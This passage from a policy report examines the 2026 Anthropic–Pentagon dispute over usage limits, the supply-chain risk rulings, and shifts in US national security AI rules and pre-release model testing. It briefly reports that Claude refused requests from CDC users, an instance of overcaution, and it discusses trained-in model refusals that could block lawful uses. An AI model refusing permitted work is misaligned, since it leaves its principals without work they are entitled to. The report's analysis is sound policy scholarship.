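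The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and evaluation, certification, and the approvals software needs to run on military networks. The board's power could affect safety as much as the contract wording does. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. A 30-day target leaves little time for that, so officials could ask the board to waive any test that no statute requires. Such a waiver would be a clear case of crowding out, though outsiders would struggle to detect it.

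In autumn 2025, before the strategy was issued, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The demand for unrestricted use therefore cannot have originated in the strategy's race language. Hegseth later applied the demand to all suppliers as a rule, and a presidential memorandum in 2026 extended such terms across government.

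### The two limits and the ultimatum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to early March 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei's main objection on surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A more reliable model could resolve that objection, but the legal objection to surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law.

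The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. Michael argued that contract terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He also said that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If accurate, his account is the best practical evidence for the government's side, because a unit under attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

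Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a government that believes a product is dangerous does not usually force its maker to keep supplying it.

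Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He said the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk". About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

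In securitisation theory's terms, Trump and Hegseth presented a contract dispute as a threat to soldiers' lives and used that threat to justify measures far outside ordinary purchasing. The threat they described came from an American supplier's terms of service. Neither man mentioned China in his statement, though it is the rival in most American talk of an AI race.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said it had kept similar limits, but its contract allowed all lawful purposes and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. The restriction would therefore last only as long as those requirements did. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". The Pentagon also had other choices. In January Hegseth had announced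 that its networks, including classified ones, would carry xAI's chatbot Grok, and his strategy also provided for Google's Gemini.

### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The laws have similar wording, but their differences shaped the court cases that followed.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
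|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| Systems it covers | National security systems | Information technology that agencies or their contractors use |
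| Findings in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay for urgent security reasons |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court with jurisdiction |

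Congress wrote § 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. In 2012 the department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A designation under § 3252 bars a company from contracts and subcontracts that involve national security systems, such as those for intelligence or the command of forces. It gives the secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over a contractor's unrelated business.

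Hegseth's public order therefore went far beyond his legal power, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers also read the § 3252 designation narrowly in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under a general licence, contractors could also use it to write software for a national security system.

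The 2018 law, § 4713, gives any agency head a broader power to refuse contracts with a supplier and to stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The Pentagon invoked the exception for urgent security needs and gave Anthropic a chance to respond only afterwards. On 5 March its chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts.

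### The rulings from March to August

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by ordinary means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the designation still barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts. Lin's injunction did not lift that ban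 because it applied to the other law.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as covering hidden acts by an adversary, not a company's open insistence on a contract term, even if the buyer finds it stubborn.

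The evidence for the designation was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael prepared it while negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

Michael's main warning was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Many software suppliers could do the same, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The government said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted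 it, which Michael attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

His conduct made it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, two days after the memorandum, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.

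### The appeals ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about § 4713 a month later, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

The majority's reading of the statute depended on how it defined two verbs, "manipulate" and "deny". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, sets out the argument. Anthropic maintained that Congress meant hostile acts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Under these definitions, the risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and a supplier can pose one without having a bad motive or hiding anything.

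The majority then applied this reading to Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The judges rejected the free-speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. They also held that prompt notice and a later chance to object satisfied due process.

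Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding from its text and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor counts as a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a contractual restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

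The statutory text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which favors the majority's view that a loyal American company can qualify. But both lists begin with sabotage and malicious insertion, and it would be odd for such a list to end with openly enforcing a contract. Kevin Frazier makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (*Lawfare*, 2026), faulting the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

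The two courts also disagreed about how much the same events proved. In one example, Claude had refused requests from users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had been using the commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the overseas operation. Lin's record did not show what the concern was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas and Rao gave the Pentagon's judgment more weight. At the hearing in May, they had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

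Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between limiting a model by contract and limiting it by training. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Training affects how the model itself responds to instructions. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to follow broad principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse a lawful order that no contract term prohibits. That is a reasonable worry for a military buyer, but removing the two bans from the contract would not resolve it. The Pentagon could address it by testing the model on its planned uses, as it already does before approving a new version.

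On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed earlier rulings that favored the executive branch. Both judgments stand for now. Lin's judgment prevents civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, and the § 4713 designation still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

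### Security, bargaining or retaliation

The government had to cite national security in both designations, since neither law allows an exclusion on any other ground. The sequence of events is better evidence of its motives. Hegseth first raised the designation as a penalty for missing a deadline, and the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk in two years of using Claude, so the designation looks like bargaining pressure. The government later told the California court that it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms, and Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing on 27 February. That position is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which had threatened the designation only if the company refused.

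The evidence for retaliation is also strong. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, and they attacked the company's politics and its "arrogance" as well as its terms. But retaliation does not explain the whole dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic clearances and contracts during years when Amodei was publicly arguing for AI safety, and it demanded unrestricted use before the public quarrel. The disagreement over that demand explains why the Pentagon would not sign, but not why the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every civilian agency and every company that works with the military. Lin's finding of retaliation explains those steps more convincingly.

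### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's limits were safety requirements, since they restricted what the Pentagon could do with a model. They had been in force for about two years when officials cited military need to demand their removal. When Anthropic refused, the government excluded it and turned to suppliers that accepted broader terms. This is a case of national security arguments crowding out safety requirements, and the evidence is much stronger than for the AI Diffusion Rule because the limits already existed and officials opposed them directly.

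It is harder to say how much protection disappeared. The limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, because Anthropic could not monitor what the department did. A written promise still has some value, since a military lawyer or an inspector can cite it. The dispute removed a barrier to using AI models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous attacks, but neither court described any such use, and the Pentagon denied wanting to do either.

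The opposing view is that a supplier should never have held this power. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. The think tank filed the only outside brief on the government's side at the D.C. Circuit. Its point about accountability is a good one, because voters cannot remove a chief executive and a company can change its rules when its owners or interests change. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

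But that principle requires an accountable body to set the limits, and the "any lawful use" wording sets none, leaving the question to existing law. Amodei objected that existing law does not deal with what AI makes possible, and two civil liberties groups made a similar argument about surveillance in their brief supporting Anthropic (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Congress could fill the gap with a statute on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whoever supplied the model. Without one, the protection depends largely on the department's internal policies, which its own officials can change.

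The government could have asserted its authority without the designation by letting the contract lapse and buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Unlike a lapsed contract, the designation made refusal expensive for other companies too. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with worries about being associated with it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that has watched this may decide not to propose a safety limit in its next defence contract, which would leave no rejected draft to show that the limit was considered.

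## The 2024 and 2026 presidential memoranda on AI in national security

On 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave all US national security agencies new rules on AI. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had signed on 24 October 2024. These memoranda are presidential orders to agencies. They need no vote in Congress, but outsiders cannot enforce them in court and the next president can cancel them.

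Both presidents wanted the United States to lead in military and intelligence AI, and both cited rivals. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that a government that failed to act with "responsible speed" risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Biden called testing essential to keeping the American lead, while Trump blamed earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy".

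### Biden's plan for testing models

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have their frontier models tested before and after release. The institute was to examine whether a model could help with hacking or biological and chemical weapons, and how far it could act on its own. Its tests could also cover privacy, discrimination and free expression. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. Biden gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.

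A civilian, unclassified tester can discuss its findings with company engineers who have no security clearance, and can look at harms that a military buyer might ignore. But the testing was voluntary, and the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, before the memorandum. The memorandum is therefore a weak example of enabling, since it gave a presidential mandate to an existing safety practice.

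### Prohibited and high-impact uses

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for the government's own use of AI. It banned agencies outright from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) gives the suppression of free speech as another example. The framework also prohibited agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

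A use counted as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger safety, rights or national security. Examples include classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone before military action. Agencies could go ahead with these uses if they followed minimum practices. They had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and have it reviewed by people who had not built it. They also had to train its operators, warn them against trusting it too much, and monitor it in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations.

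The minimum practices probably mattered more than the prohibitions. Several of the prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct, such as unlawfully suppressing speech, so they added little to existing law. The minimum practices included independent review, which no general statute required for systems that help choose targets.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump organised his policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means removing "unnecessary barriers" and giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Adaptation means that agencies should draw on many suppliers, using commercial or open-source AI where they can and building their own where they cannot.

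The assurance policy contains most of the safety duties. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires agencies to test them. Trump defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct it. He also told agencies to prioritise research on both. These requirements overlap with what AI safety researchers want, although their stated purpose is to protect American forces and their missions.

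Under the heading of accountability, the 2026 memorandum bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor, to build in ideological bias, or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The censorship ban is broader than Biden's in one respect, because it omits the word "unlawfully". The surveillance ban, however, permits whatever the law and the agency's superiors allow. It does not address Dario Amodei's objection, made during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that existing law fails to cover the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

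Commanders and agency heads are responsible for respecting these limits. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties strong but its enforcement weak, because the memorandum creates no oversight body or reporting duty to back it up. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is harsher and describes the references to constitutional rights as "lip service". Privacy and intelligence oversight laws still apply, so a breach could still be punished.

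### Ending contracts with uncooperative companies

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Part of this is a sensible safety requirement, since an unannounced update to a model can make earlier test results worthless. The order also closely matches the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic, and the memorandum refers to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but the dispute probably influenced the text.

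Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with any of the four policies. They can do so by declaring the supplier at fault ("for default") or without assigning fault ("for convenience"). Federal agencies could already end most contracts for convenience, but the president now requires them to end contracts with such companies. An agency that needs a company's product can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

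The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets the memorandum as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may apply it that way, but this interpretation goes further than the text, which does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A contract term against mass surveillance does not by itself enable a company to stop the government. Restrictions that a company trains into a model are closer to what the memorandum prohibits, because a model that refuses an instruction prevents a use.

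### The autonomous weapons directive and the other deadlines

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update DoD Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered annual reviews after that. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and must test them in realistic conditions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, with exceptions for some defensive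 weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles approaching a crewed ship.

The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise human judgement by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. Small Wars Journal predicted that the update might loosen the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones, but a firm requirement for a human in the loop would be stricter than the current text.

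The update was due on 3 September 2026. There appear to be no public reports of a revised version, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or what the new text requires. A weaker directive could loosen the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract, because that limit depends partly on department policy. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

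Congress may limit the Pentagon's choices. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

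Three other documents were due on 3 September: governance rules for AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for access to computing power. Agencies had until 3 October to produce, among other things, a joint strategy on AI risks and standard testing methods. It is unclear which of these deadlines they met. Outsiders cannot check the annex, and the government will publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so some of the safety requirements may remain secret.

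The governance rules matter most because they are the most likely replacement for Biden's minimum practices. Trump told officials to keep them as close as appropriate to the civilian rules set out in M-25-21, a 2025 White House budget office memo. That memo requires risk management for high-impact AI, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). If officials followed it closely, they may have restored many of Biden's practices.

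### What changed between the two memoranda

On the day Trump signed NSPM-11, it cancelled NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which includes the framework. Agencies could keep their internal policies until the new guidance came out. The table compares the two presidents' published rules and leaves out the classified annexes and anything agencies have issued since June 2026.

| Subject | Biden, 2024 | Trump, 2026 | Result |
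|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | A responsible human chain of command | Commanders and agency heads accountable | Kept |
| Speech and surveillance | Specific prohibitions | General bans on censorship and on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | Censorship ban kept, surveillance limits weakened |
| AI and nuclear weapons | Human in the loop for critical actions | Not mentioned | Dropped |
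| Civilian casualty estimates | Only with rigorous testing and trained oversight | No specific rule | Dropped |
| High-impact uses | Listed minimum practices, with written waivers | New governance rules due in 90 days | Dropped until replaced |
| Testing of government systems | Realistic tests and independent review | Testing required, with methods due in 120 days | Weakened until agencies issue the methods |
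| Testing of companies' frontier models | Voluntary, led by a civilian institute | Not mentioned | Dropped from the memorandum |
| International AI governance | One of three main objectives | Sharing findings about foreign threats with allies | Weakened |
| Suppliers' power over systems | No specific rule | No disabling or unapproved changes | Added |
| Uncooperative companies | No specific rule | Agencies must end their contracts | Added |
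| Autonomous weapons directive | 2023 version in force | Update in 90 days, then yearly review | Added |

Some of the omissions matter less than they seem. The Pentagon also promised to keep a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so removing this rule from the memorandum did not authorise automated nuclear decisions. Trump dealt with the testing of companies' models separately, in an executive order signed three days earlier.

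The loss of the minimum practices is a case of crowding out, at least until the agencies replace them. Trump justified the change partly by pointing to competitors deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He might have cancelled Biden's rules anyway, since he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. But he left NSM-25 in place for more than 16 months after that, which suggests party politics was not the whole reason.

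### An AI tool that proposes targets

Suppose an army unit wants software that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio signals. The software marks vehicles that are probably rocket launchers, ranks them as targets and estimates how many civilians are near each one. An officer approves or rejects every strike.

Biden's framework would have allowed the casualty estimates only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The tool as a whole would have counted as high-impact, because its rankings would be a principal basis for decisions to kill. Before using it, the Pentagon would have had to compare its risks and benefits, test it in realistic conditions and have people outside the development team review the results. If the unit needed the tool sooner, the department's chief AI officer could have waived some of these steps, but the waiver would have left a written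 record.

NSPM-11 still requires the tool to be reliable and controllable and the Pentagon to test it, and it makes the commander accountable for the tool's lawful use. But it does not require an independent review, set conditions for casualty estimates, or call for a written waiver if the unit skips a step, though the new governance rules may do so.

The two sets of rules would also treat the supplier differently. Suppose the supplier has trained its model not to rank any target close to a hospital. Biden's framework had no rule against such a restriction. Under NSPM-11, officials could argue that the supplier has kept the power to prevent a use of the model, and could demand that it remove the restriction even if the commander wants to keep it.

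The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would probably not require senior officials to approve the tool, because an officer selects each target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that chooses what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopts this view, tools like this one could face senior review for the first time, and the revised directive would be stricter than the 2023 version. There is little agreement on what should count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the current definitions need only an update.

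### How much risk is acceptable

A test can measure how often such a tool is wrong, but somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the wrong people are making this decision. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods of risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. In his view, engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that elected representatives and regulators largely made those decisions, even during an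 arms race with the Soviet Union.

No public body has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have set looser standards of their own and justified them by citing a supposed race with China. They also accuse these groups of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and weakening their meaning, so that a system can seem to meet a military standard when it does not. An army that relies on such systems may make deadly mistakes or give its enemies new weaknesses to exploit, so standards lowered in the name of national security could end up harming it.

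The two memoranda partly support this argument. Neither president set a maximum error rate for any use of AI, but Biden's framework at least required agencies to write down the risks and compare them with the benefits. Trump left the testing methods to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If those methods include a limit on acceptable errors, officials could set it in secret, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West want that decision made publicly. Their doubts about AI's military usefulness are less persuasive, because they rest on evidence from early 2025 or before, and models have improved greatly since then.

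Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their objection goes too far for targeting, where people already do the work and make fatal mistakes. But comparing error rates is not enough. Suppose analysts propose 50 targets a week and are wrong about 6% of them, while a new tool proposes 500 and is wrong about 2%. The tool's error rate is a third of the analysts', but the number of wrong targets rises from 3 to 10 a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the 490 correct targets, and neither memorandum includes guidance for commanders on how to weigh those against the wrong ones.

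The opposing argument is that slow adoption is itself dangerous. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not fully do what people intend. NSPM-11 adds that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If a tool is better than current methods, more people die with each month of review, and an enemy with a faster system may strike first. Biden accepted part of this argument when he called for "responsible speed". But not all supporters of NSPM-11 want less testing. In ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the group's president, Brad Carson, praises the memorandum partly for its investment in testing and evaluation.

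The argument for speed is strongest for tools that have already passed realistic tests, and it justifies removing a safeguard only if that safeguard causes much of the delay. A review by the Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, gives some reason to doubt that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI do so. The watchdog surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The principles are not binding, and the office that helps staff apply them had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. Officials said more access to expertise would help them use AI responsibly.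 The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but principles that teams can ignore are unlikely to delay them much.

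## US government testing of models before release

President Trump set the rules for testing companies' frontier models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The order gave the central role in the process to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. Until then, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department had handled the testing and published many of its findings.

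### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

That office began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the agreements did not cover other frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests. The institute and its British counterpart still published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 a month later. The tests covered hacking, biology and software development.

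In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Its new mandate concentrated on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It did not mention privacy or discrimination, which Biden had allowed the institute to include in its tests. Lutnick also gave CAISI the new tasks of examining foreign AI systems for back doors and covert influence, and opposing what he considered burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

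CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for the most serious kinds of misuse, so more of the institute's work survived than Lutnick's language suggested. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department announced in early 2026 that it had signed agreements with leading developers for CAISI to test their models before release.

### Mythos and the May draft

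Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in spring 2026, was so good at hacking that the company limited it to selected firms, mostly ones whose software supports the internet and other critical infrastructure. The White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes this as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Officials paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it was almost as capable.

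The Commerce Department hoped to keep CAISI in charge of a permanent testing system, but the intelligence agencies wanted to run it themselves. Their practical argument was that CAISI's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the same expertise in advanced hacking. The president's advisers also disagreed about how strict the system should be. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested something like the approval process for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

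The compromise was a voluntary review, in which companies could give national security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated support. Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way".

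David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that morning. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop frontier models, made similar calls. One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, though that does little to explain why Trump criticised the text.

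Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The revision cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the consultations, above the director of NIST. The leaked May draft already contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, so that clause was not a concession to Sacks.

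The race with China was therefore the public reason for a delay of less than two weeks, after which the testing period shrank by two-thirds. This is a mild case of crowding out, and lobbying by companies that would have faced the review explains it about as well as fear of China does.

A shorter period also has an advantage, because testers would have fewer models to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at once if they had 90 days for each, and about two if they had 30. But outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them, Rosen and O'Brien write in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy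 that mostly welcomes the order.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

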